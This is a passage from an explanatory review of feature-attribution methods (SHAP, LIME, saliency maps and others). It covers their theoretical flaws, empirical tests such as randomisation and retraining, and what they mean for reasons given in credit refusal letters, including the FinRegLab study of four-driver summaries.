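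*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to sets of features that the calculation should not have counted. In the example, the late payments get their entire score from the ordering that reveals them before the customer's membership of the scheme. Huang and Marques-Silva's objection seems right here, because she wants to know why she was charged 10%, and the model had her membership status when it set that rate. The score can still be defended as an answer to a different question, since late payments do make a high rate more likely for someone whose membership is unknown.

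*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues show the same problem in models with continuous outputs, including smooth ones and ones with a limit on how fast the output can change. These proofs establish that bad cases exist, but not how often a trained credit model produces one. *A Refutation* leaves the distribution of such functions to later research.

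The software usually only estimates the Shapley values, which adds further errors. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* compared the software's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 cases from six small data sets, and the full order matched in only 113.

### Replies and corrected scores

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that defining explanations as the smallest sets, rather than as minimal sets, would change the verdict little, because most of its examples have only one minimal set. It adds that the Shapley values also fail to match adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the prediction.

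Some researchers also defend SHAP on its record. Those quoted by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* acknowledge its limitations but point to discoveries made with its help and to more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé et al. reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and that expert checks of the results are error-prone for complex models. When later experiments confirm a discovery, they do show that SHAP can suggest good hypotheses, but a refused applicant gets no such confirmation of the reasons they are given.

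The same researchers have proposed corrected scores, which keep the Shapley formula but change the value function:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the interest-rate example, membership now scores 1 and late payments score 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same approach, which always gives an irrelevant feature a score of 0.

The corrected scores solve one problem for a refusal letter but create others. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that they are never negative, so a lender can't use their signs to tell which features counted against an applicant and which counted for her. If a model always treats a better value of a feature as lowering the risk, a feature on which she is good but not perfect can also score above zero. This is because a set of features guarantees a refusal only if she would be refused even with perfect values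 for everything else. For example, the average age of the invented applicant's accounts lowered her estimated risk but could still appear among the reasons for refusing her.

The scores are also hard to compute, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that they are at least as hard to compute as the originals. The 2026 paper describes nuSHAP, a tool that estimates them by sampling. For complex models, the tool checks only a sample of cases to decide whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. If that sample is the training data and nobody else in it has an income of exactly £31,274, her income alone passes the check, because the sample contains no counterexample.

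Létoffé and colleagues compare the two tools' five highest-ranked features on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small data set on irises. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which fits the lower results but not the higher ones. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better unless one already accepts their definition of relevance.

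### Recourse and robustness

People want attributions to provide recourse, meaning that changing the features as the scores indicate leads to a better outcome. They also want attributions to be robust, meaning that two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical scores. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can always do both. Bilodeau and colleagues summarise the result as showing that methods whose scores change continuously, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to provide recourse where the right direction of change switches.

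For example, suppose a lender offers small loans of up to £5,000 and secured loans of £15,000 or more, and refuses anything in between. An applicant who requests £9,000 is closer to approval if she lowers her request, while one who requests £11,000 is closer if she raises it. A score that indicates the nearer route must be negative for the first and positive for the second. If the score changes gradually, it passes through zero somewhere between them, and an applicant at that point gets no direction. If it jumps, two people whose requests differ by a pound get opposite advice.

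A short list of reasons can be unstable even when the scores behind it are robust. A small change in the data can move one feature onto the list and another off it, as with the invented applicant's income and late payments. The theorem concerns a single set of scores per applicant, but a letter can describe more than one way to be accepted. Telling everyone who asks for between £5,000 and £15,000 that the lender accepts requests of up to £5,000 or at least £15,000 would be both useful and stable.

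### Each method fits its own neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simple function over some neighbourhood. The methods differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure how far that function is from the model. According to Bilodeau and colleagues' summary, Han and colleagues also prove that every such method has a neighbourhood where its explanation doesn't match the model.

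The curve g(x) = 3x − 2x² shows how two such approximations can conflict. The straight line that best fits the curve from 0 to 1 has a slope of +1, while the one that best fits it very close to 1 has a slope of −1. Each line describes the model correctly over the range where it was fitted but would be misleading about the other range.

A lender can use this to choose a method. To explain why an applicant's risk is above the average, the lender needs an approximation that covers the distance from the average to her. To advise her on a small change, it needs one fitted close to her. A single list of reasons often has to serve both purposes, and its wording doesn't show which neighbourhood the scores came from. Han and colleagues' result allows for cases where the misfit is small. If the model is nearly linear over the range that matters, one list may serve both purposes well.

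### What restricting the model can achieve

These results leave open whether attributions work better for simpler models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that attributions work only for simple models. They start with the set of all models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if the models in this set that also fit the explanation form a less complex set than the original. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random noise.

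By this standard, SHAP scores and anchors are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are about shallow ones. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative about differentiable functions in general, but gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small, and counterfactuals if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties of their models, or confirm that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

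They conclude that for complex models, local explanations provide no "tangible information whatsoever" about the decision function. An explanation such as "With £2,000 less card debt, you would have got the loan" is uninformative in their sense because it reveals almost nothing about how the model treats everyone else. It is still useful to the applicant, because it rules out every model that would refuse her even with that much less debt, and it tells her something she can act on. Their conclusion matters more to a regulator who hopes to understand a lender's model by collecting the letters it sends to applicants.

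The positive results also have limits. The result for shallow trees applies to single trees, but a gradient-boosted credit model may add up hundreds of them, which together can behave like one very deep tree. Additive models have no hidden interactions, and in these models SHAP recovers each feature's own function, minus its average. But f and g at the start of this section are additive, since each has only one feature, and their scores still didn't show what a small change would do. Correlated features cause problems even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that single-feature scores can't represent some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can.

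Lenders can also require a model to be monotonic, so that more late payments, for example, never lower the estimated risk. The direction of a change is then known in advance, so nobody has to infer it from the score. The interest-rate example can't arise either, because its contributions cancel as a result of the scheme raising the rate for people with clean records and lowering it for people with late payments, which a monotonic model can't do.

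The size of an effect remains uncertain. In the earlier late-payments example, the risk score reached its maximum of 1 at the first late payment. Suppose a second model's score rises by 0.5 with each of the first two late payments. Both models are monotonic, and both give an applicant with two late payments an attribution of 1 against a baseline of no late payments. If she has one late payment corrected, her score stays at 1 in the first model and falls to 0.5 in the second.

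Irrelevant features can still appear among the reasons. For example, a monotonic model might refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and anyone with both late payments and heavy card use. Assume that all combinations of these three features are equally common. If an applicant has a bankruptcy and late payments but uses her card lightly, the Shapley values for her refusal are +10/24 for the bankruptcy, +1/24 for the late payments and −2/24 for her card use. A letter listing every feature with a positive value would give late payments as the second reason. But the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal, and without it she would have been approved despite the late payments, because her card use is light.

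## Tests of attribution methods on trained models

The proofs leave open how often attributions mislead for the models people train and use. Measuring this is difficult because nobody knows a complex model's true reasons, which leaves nothing to check an explanation against. The easiest substitute is a person's opinion of what should matter, but *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that this invites confirmation bias. If a heat map highlights the dog in a photograph, people tend to conclude that the network used the dog, although it may have used something else. Some researchers make the comparison more systematic by checking the map against a box that someone has drawn around the object. This gives a number, but it still measures only plausibility, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

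Other tests don't rely on human opinion. Researchers randomise the model's parameters and check whether the explanation changes, use data built so that the important features are known, remove the features with the highest scores, or compare several methods with one another.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using any trained model. A method that mostly traces outlines would produce convincing pictures for any network, including a useless one.

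"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. It replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. The largest network tested was Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet photographs, and the smaller ones were trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed.

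The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and without the signs, the maps from before and after randomisation were still correlated. With the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies slopes by the image's pixel values. Something similar could happen with credit data. In a linear model, a Shapley value is a coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so an applicant's most unusual values may rank high under many different models, while the signs of their Shapley values change from one model to the next.

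In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. A lender could run the same test by shuffling which past customers defaulted and retraining its model. If the reasons in its letters hardly changed, those reasons would reveal little about how the real model connects a credit record with default.

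Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticised the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that a digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map may reasonably highlight it whether or not the network has been trained. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the untrained network's. They judged this from example maps, which is weaker evidence than a measured similarity, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

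Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because one random map doesn't resemble another, so the test favours the speckled maps that plain gradients produce. The test also penalises maps that stay similar when the top layers are randomised, even though the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. Binder and colleagues then covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured the effect on the network's output. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done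 worse than both in the randomisation test.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the test to a new method by shuffling four layers of a network in three ways. Eleven of the twelve correlations between the maps before and after shuffling were between −0.18 and 0.30, but shuffling only the fourth layer gave a correlation of 0.92. By Binder and colleagues' argument, such a high value could mean either that the method ignores the layer or that shuffling it changed the network very little. A method that fails the test therefore needs further investigation, though passing does not show that a method is right.

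### Planting a known answer

Zhou and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew what a model had to be using. They collected photographs of pairs of bird species that are easy to confuse and reassigned the species labels at random, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered every picture that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. A network could do better than guessing only by using the alteration.

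The researchers trained 100 networks of a standard type, ResNet-34, and 70% of them classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. For these accurate networks, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered area. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered area covered 40% of the picture, 69% of SHAP's attribution fell inside it on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The results also depended strongly on the type of alteration.

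This measure is stricter than needed to judge a short list of reasons. If the other 31% was spread thinly over thousands of pixels, the highest-scoring parts of the picture could still all have been inside the altered area, and a summary of only those parts would have been correct. The average share doesn't show whether this happened.

The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing, even though a network can use either fact. Lenders often refuse people because they lack something, such as a long credit history. The problem may be smaller for a credit model, because a short history still appears in the data as a number that can be given an attribution score.

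Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights on 12,000 beer reviews. They labelled each review positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received just 8.6% of the attention. Their average share over 11 training runs was 10.3%, so someone reading the attention weights would not have discovered that the network relied on them.

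Zhou and colleagues had more success with rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text using only those. Most of these models selected almost exactly the right words. But when the researchers made articles such as "the" match the label in only half of each review, one type of rationale model also selected articles from the other half, which were irrelevant.

An earlier benchmark of this kind, Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), suggested that some methods are more likely than others to give high scores to features that matter little. Zhou and colleagues object that a model trained on such data could ignore the planted object and rely on the background, which is why they randomised the labels. They recommend that developers test an explanation method on a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature before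 applying it to the real one. For example, a lender could shuffle past outcomes, add an invented column that predicts the shuffled outcomes perfectly, train a model and check that the method ranks this column first among the reasons.

In all these tests, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case where the user doesn't know which misleading cue the model has learned. They trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues and tested feature attribution, concept activation and rankings of influential training examples. These methods were ineffective at revealing an unknown cue, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. *Explainer Divergence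 Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. Still, if a lender's reasons never mention a suspicious feature, that is weak evidence that its model doesn't use one.

### Removing the highest-scoring features

A deletion test can remove features one at a time, in order of their scores, and record how quickly the prediction changes. The test can fail when a remaining feature is enough to produce the same prediction, as the duplicated delinquency record showed.

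Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. When grey squares cover parts of a photograph, the network's output may change because the picture is strange, whether or not the covered parts mattered. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to reduce this problem. In a credit file, deletion, like marginal averaging, can create applicants who couldn't exist.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve this by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-scoring pixels from the pictures and trains a new network on the altered data, so that altered pictures are no longer strange to it. If the new network's accuracy drops, the removed pixels contained useful information. The procedure takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method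 and each level of removal.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran this test on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage, so they smoothed their own method's maps, which then did as well as the other two.

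That result suggests a flaw in the test, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. When scattered pixels are removed, a new network can use their neighbours instead, but removing a whole patch removes all the information in it. A blurry map may therefore score better without being more faithful.

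Retraining can be similarly misleading for tabular data, because it tests which features are useful for predicting the outcome, not which ones the original model used. Hooker and colleagues note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Suppose a lender's model relies on card balance, and a researcher removes that column and retrains. The new model can use balance as a share of the limit and be just as accurate. The researcher might conclude that card balance was unimportant, although the original model used it to refuse the applicant.

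An attribution method can do well on one test and badly on another. Guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, passed Yona and Greenfeld's version, did well when Binder and colleagues covered parts of images, and did badly when researchers retrained the network. SHAP did best at finding planted alterations, but DeepSHAP was in the weaker group in the retraining test. These results do not establish which method is best for credit decisions, because they come from image-processing networks, mostly of types now several years old, whereas lenders often use gradient-boosted trees. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* calls the choice of metric contentious.

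### Comparing methods with one another

When several methods explain the same prediction, a researcher can at least measure how far they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured agreement among LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used records of 4,937 criminal defendants (seven features each) and 1,000 German loan applicants (20 features each), as well as a large set of news articles and photographs. They count eight models, including logistic regression, decision-tree models and neural networks.

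Their measures fit the way services shorten attributions. Suppose two methods give these top four features for the invented applicant, ranked by size without regard to sign, where a plus means that the feature raised her estimated risk:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age of oldest account (+) | Age of oldest account (+) |
| 2 | Average age of accounts (−) | Average age of accounts (+) |
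| 3 | Income against loan size (+) | Late payments (+) |
| 4 | Late payments (+) | Card balance (+) |

Three of the four features are on both lists, so feature agreement is 75%. Two are in the same position, so rank agreement is 50%. Two have the same sign on both lists, so sign agreement is also 50%. Only the age of her oldest account has the same position and sign on both, so signed rank agreement is 25%. Krishna and colleagues also calculated rank correlations over whole sets of features and the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order.

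Agreement between methods varied greatly with the type of data. For news text, the comparison covered the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of these words in the same position. For photographs divided into segments, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features and gave 85% of them the same rank. But for single pixels, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so the two rankings were practically unrelated.

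The results for tabular data are the most relevant to lenders. On the data about defendants, the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so the relatively high feature agreement means little. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, which has more features and so more possible rankings. Rank agreement also fell as the lists got longer, so two methods are more likely to agree on the leading reason than on the fourth. This is some support for giving fewer reasons.

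On the defendants' data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Much of this disagreement may come from the methods measuring different things, since the first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by feature values or by their distance from a baseline. Two methods can therefore give different scores that are both correct. Suppose a linear credit model gives income a large coefficient, and an applicant has exactly average income. The gradient gives income a high score because changing it would change the model's output a lot, while SHAP gives it zero because her income is no different from the average.

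When two methods disagree, the top features depend on the method as well as the model, so a letter based on one method might have given different reasons under another. The disagreement proves that a method is wrong only if both were supposed to calculate the same quantity. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. For example, SmoothGrad averages gradients, so it will often share the gradient's faults.

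Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used such methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to understand the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features, and 24 thought the raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared directly. The sample is small and includes only people who already used these tools, so the 84% doesn't apply to data scientists in general.

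In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it. In about a third of the responses, participants cited a method's theory or publication date, and in another third they said one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, and 36% had no clear way to resolve the disagreements.

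### Changing how a feature is recorded

A lender can get different reasons from the same attribution method by recording a feature differently. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this with US census data on 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, first with exact ages and then with ages grouped into ranges. They varied the number of ranges, using either ranges of equal width or ranges with equal numbers of people.

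With fewer ranges, age tended to matter less. For some people, its rank changed by as many as 20 positions, which was possible with only eight features because each value of a categorical feature, such as each occupation, had its own column. Among people for whom exact age had ranked first, age often dropped three to five positions.

Part of this change may be real, because Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each set of ranges, and a model that sees only broad ranges may rely less on age. But they also give an example where the model stayed the same. They divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced one person's exact age with the median age of one of the ranges. Age then fell from first to fifth among the features.

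They explain the effect with an invented loan applicant aged 30, in a data set where most people are older. Her exact age is unusual, so it can account for much of the difference between her prediction and the average. If the lender records only whether she is under 50, she has the same value as most other applicants, and her age can account for much less. The same could happen with the age of the invented applicant's oldest account. If it were recorded in months, it might be the leading reason for her refusal, but if it were recorded only as "under ten years", it might not be listed among the reasons.

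Recoding categories had similar effects. When Hwang and colleagues recoded race as one group against everyone else, its average importance fell whichever group they singled out, and it fell sharply when they compared Asian people with the rest. Developers often recode categories this way for practical reasons, such as when some groups are too small to analyse separately. A developer can also deliberately produce explanations that hide a feature the model uses.

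A service that reports categories of reasons can also present one fact as several reasons if it codes that fact as several columns. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker". An explanation could then list being a non-smoker and not being a smoker as two reasons for a low risk of lung cancer, taking up two places on a short list. The researchers avoid this for race by adding up the scores of all the race columns before ranking race against other features.

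## A test of four-reason summaries on credit data

The credit data in the tests above had only 20 features, while lenders may have to pick four reasons from several hundred features. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested tools on that task using the records of real US credit card applicants. The study was a joint project of FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and two Stanford economists. FinRegLab published it in July 2023, and newer versions of the tools may do better or worse.

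### Data, models and tools

The records came from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether an applicant would go bankrupt or seriously default on any credit card within two years. The features included late payments, balances, limits, account ages and credit inquiries, but not income. Flags for missing and extreme values brought the total number of features to 652.

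Blattner and colleagues trained two complex models, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees built with XGBoost, on all 652 features. They also trained two simple models, a logistic regression and a smaller neural network, on 44 features. The XGBoost model gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

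They then randomly selected 3,000 applicants whose default risk XGBoost estimated at above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five companies used their own tools to name four drivers for each applicant, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Four of the nine tools ranked features by raw SHAP values, so they picked the features that most raised the estimated risk. Two ranked features by absolute SHAP values, so they could also pick features that lowered it. The other three used LIME.

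### Two tests of faithfulness

The first test looked for each applicant's nearest neighbour, the person whose values for the four drivers were most like hers. If those drivers capture why the model refused her, it should usually refuse her neighbour too. The second test changed the four drivers and measured how far her estimated risk fell. The averages for the complex models were:

| Drivers chosen by | Neighbours approved | Change in estimated risk | Applicants approved after the changes |
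|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

Raw SHAP did very well on the first test. LIME did little better than a random choice, and changing its drivers slightly raised the average risk. The two tools that ranked by absolute SHAP values fell in between. The published averages imply that roughly 19% of their neighbours would have been approved. Ignoring the sign of a score therefore seems to reduce accuracy a lot, though only two tools support this.

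Even with the best tool, the changes led to approval for only 15% of applicants. Not all the changes were favourable, though. Blattner and colleagues moved each numeric feature by one standard deviation in the direction that should lower the risk, within the range found in the data, but they flipped every yes-or-no feature regardless of direction and replaced categories at random. They report similar results from a stricter version that left a feature unchanged if changing it would have hurt the applicant.

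Four features can identify refused applicants well even if changing them would only slightly lower an applicant's estimated risk. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 30%, and 20 closely related features about late payments each add 0.10 to her log-odds of default. Another applicant who matches her on four of these features probably resembles her on the other 16, so the model will probably refuse both. If she removes the effect of only those four, her log-odds fall by 0.40 and her estimated risk falls to 22%, still well above the 10% threshold. Removing the effect of all 20 would lower it to about 5%.

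Blattner and colleagues offer much the same explanation, but they didn't test it by moving whole groups of related features together. The number of features can't be the only cause. On the logistic regression, which has 44 features, changing the raw SHAP drivers led to approval for 9% of applicants on average, although the best of these tools reached 27%. Many applicants had risks so far above 10% that no modest change to four features would have been enough. The LIME tools did better on this model, averaging 16%, perhaps because logistic regression is linear in log-odds, which suits LIME.

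A tool could pass the neighbour test by naming a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is closely correlated with one the model uses. To check for this, Blattner and colleagues replaced each driver with the feature most correlated with it and repeated the second test. The raw SHAP drivers always lowered the risk more than their substitutes did, while the LIME drivers did so only 56% of the time. This is good evidence that raw SHAP finds features the model responds to, but it doesn't prove that they are the four most important ones.

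### How much grouping improves agreement

On average, two raw SHAP tools explaining the same refusal by a complex model shared 1.79 of their four drivers. Blattner and colleagues also counted matches after sorting the drivers into categories. One scheme had 14 categories for the type of information, such as credit limit or severe delinquency. Another had four for the type of loan: mortgages, home equity credit lines, credit cards and all loans together. A third combined the two into 56 categories.

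Coarse categories produce some matches by chance. To estimate how many, suppose that each tool picks its four drivers independently, that all C categories are equally likely, and that two drivers from the same category can both count as matches. If X is the number of one tool's drivers in a given category, the expected number of matches is

C × [ P(X ≥ 1)² + P(X ≥ 2)² + P(X ≥ 3)² + P(X ≥ 4)² ]

where X follows a binomial distribution with four draws and a probability of 1/C.

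| Drivers sorted into | Matches between raw SHAP tools | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 652 single features | 1.79 | 0.02 |
| 56 categories | 2.13 | 0.3 |
| 14 categories | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 4 categories | 3.10 | 2.2 |

The coarsest scheme, which has four categories, can be misleading. On the complex models, two LIME tools shared only 0.31 drivers on average, but with four categories they appeared to agree on 2.41, barely more than the 2.2 expected by chance.

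For raw SHAP, the 1.79 exact matches are real agreement and remain matches under any grouping, so grouping can only add matches among the other 2.2 or so drivers that each tool listed. If those drivers fell into categories at random, they would add roughly 0.1 matches with 56 categories, 0.3 to 0.4 with 14, and nearly one with four. The actual gains were 0.34, 0.46 and 1.31, so chance could account for about a third of the gain with 56 categories and most of it with 14 or four. That leaves a real gain of between a tenth and two-fifths of a driver under each scheme, and probably less, because some categories contain far more features than others, which makes accidental matches more likely.

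When drivers were grouped into 14 categories, the tools still differed on an average of 1.75 of their four drivers, down from 2.21. Only grouping by the four loan types removed more than half of the disagreement, and a letter that gave "credit cards" as a reason would tell the applicant almost nothing. Blattner and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that grouping or allowing for correlations removes much of the disagreement among the more faithful tools. The published figures for the four loan types contain an error. They give an average agreement of 3.51 drivers over all pairs of tools, but given the averages for pairs of SHAP tools and pairs of LIME tools, the mixed pairs would have to agree on 4.3 drivers out of four.

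The paper's other evidence is that the drivers from two raw SHAP tools had an average correlation of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs of features. The average of 45 includes a score of 100 whenever both tools put the same feature in the same position, so it doesn't show how closely related the drivers were when the tools put different features there.

The study also didn't test turning drivers into the worded reasons an applicant would read, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide what some features measured and few of the companies offered to do the wording. It therefore can't show whether wording would hide the remaining disagreements or make them worse.

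### Paths to approval

In a second task, companies proposed changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. Blattner and colleagues asked for about four changes per applicant and told the companies which features could change in that time, in which direction, and typically by how much. The researchers then applied the proposed changes to the data and reran the models.

| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved | Changes beyond any seen in a year |
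|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages of 62 and 137 changes are high because of one of the four tools tested on each complex model, which proposed 235 changes per applicant for XGBoost and 538 for the neural network. Its proposals for XGBoost succeeded for 98% of applicants, but no applicant could follow such advice. The other three tools averaged about four changes for XGBoost, and the published figures imply that these worked for only about 15% of applicants. The success rates for the large neural network are inconsistent, because the published average is below 30%, but four tools with a highest rate of 73% and a lowest of 16% must average at least 30%.

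A high success rate on a simple model could also depend on unrealistic changes. One tool got every applicant approved by the logistic regression with four changes each, but 52% of these changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in the data over a year. The researchers also changed features without working out what else would change in a real credit file. Someone who pays off a card with a personal loan lowers one balance and raises another, so her risk may fall by less than the test suggests, or by more if the payment also improves related features.

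For about 35% of applicants, the proposed path included none of the four features that the same company had named as reasons for the refusal. Both can be correct, because some causes of a refusal can't be changed within a year. But an applicant who treats the stated reasons as advice will often work on the wrong things. Different companies' paths had even less in common. For XGBoost, two companies' paths for the same applicant shared no feature in 88% of cases.

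The researchers tested the paths only by editing records. They didn't show anyone a list of drivers or a path, so the study provides no evidence about whether applicants would understand or could act on them. They also chose the refused applicants at random rather than from those close to the threshold, for whom a few changes might well be enough.

### Constraining the model instead

Five months later, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concluded that some post-hoc tools give reliable information but that no single tool is best for every task. It also described an unresolved debate about whether lenders should rely on such tools or constrain their models from the start to make them easier to explain.

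*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a 2021 Edinburgh conference paper by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, makes the case for constraints. It compares ordinary models with NeuroDecision, a neural network constrained to be monotonic. All the authors worked for the credit bureau Equifax, which owns NeuroDecision.

They first built a logistic regression as a proxy for a NeuroDecision neural network with 30 features. The proxy's leading reasons differed from the network's in content or order for 95% of consumers. This is a warning against explaining one model with another, but the comparison put the proxy at a disadvantage, because they seem to have trained it to predict default, as one would train a rival model, and not to imitate the network's scores.

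They then trained an unconstrained network on the same 56 features as another NeuroDecision model, and 99.79% of its reasons differed from that model's in content or order. This doesn't mean the unconstrained network's reasons were wrong, because different models can refuse the same person for different reasons, and even a small change in order counts as a difference. In Blattner and colleagues' study, the raw SHAP drivers for XGBoost and the large neural network overlapped by only 30% for the same applicant, although both models were trained on the same data and had similar accuracy.

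McBurnett and colleagues' examples are more persuasive than their percentages. Their unconstrained network gave people higher credit scores for owing more in overdue payments. An XGBoost model counted one person's high loan payments relative to income in their favour. McBurnett and colleagues call the resulting SHAP explanations illogical, but the explanations may be faithful to a model that behaves strangely. They come close to saying this themselves when they conclude that the problem lies in how developers build a model, not in how they explain it. Their SHAP comparisons show only one consumer at a time, so they don't establish how often such cases occur.

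A constrained model can be almost as accurate as an unconstrained one. On data from a European lender, NeuroDecision scored 0.421 on the Gini coefficient, a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from others, and XGBoost scored 0.424. Blattner and colleagues provide less partisan evidence. One company in their study built an XGBoost model with 192 features and monotonic constraints. The study doesn't match results to companies, but even the worst of the six company models ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the unconstrained XGBoost. Constraints would prevent absurd advice such as "owe more", but a constrained model with 192 related features can still spread an effect across so many of them that four drivers cover little of it.

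### What banks report doing in 2026

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (April 2026) describes current practice at large US banks. It came out of discussions in a working group of banks convened under a federal regulator's project, so it is the industry's description of its own methods. It does not report how many banks use each method.

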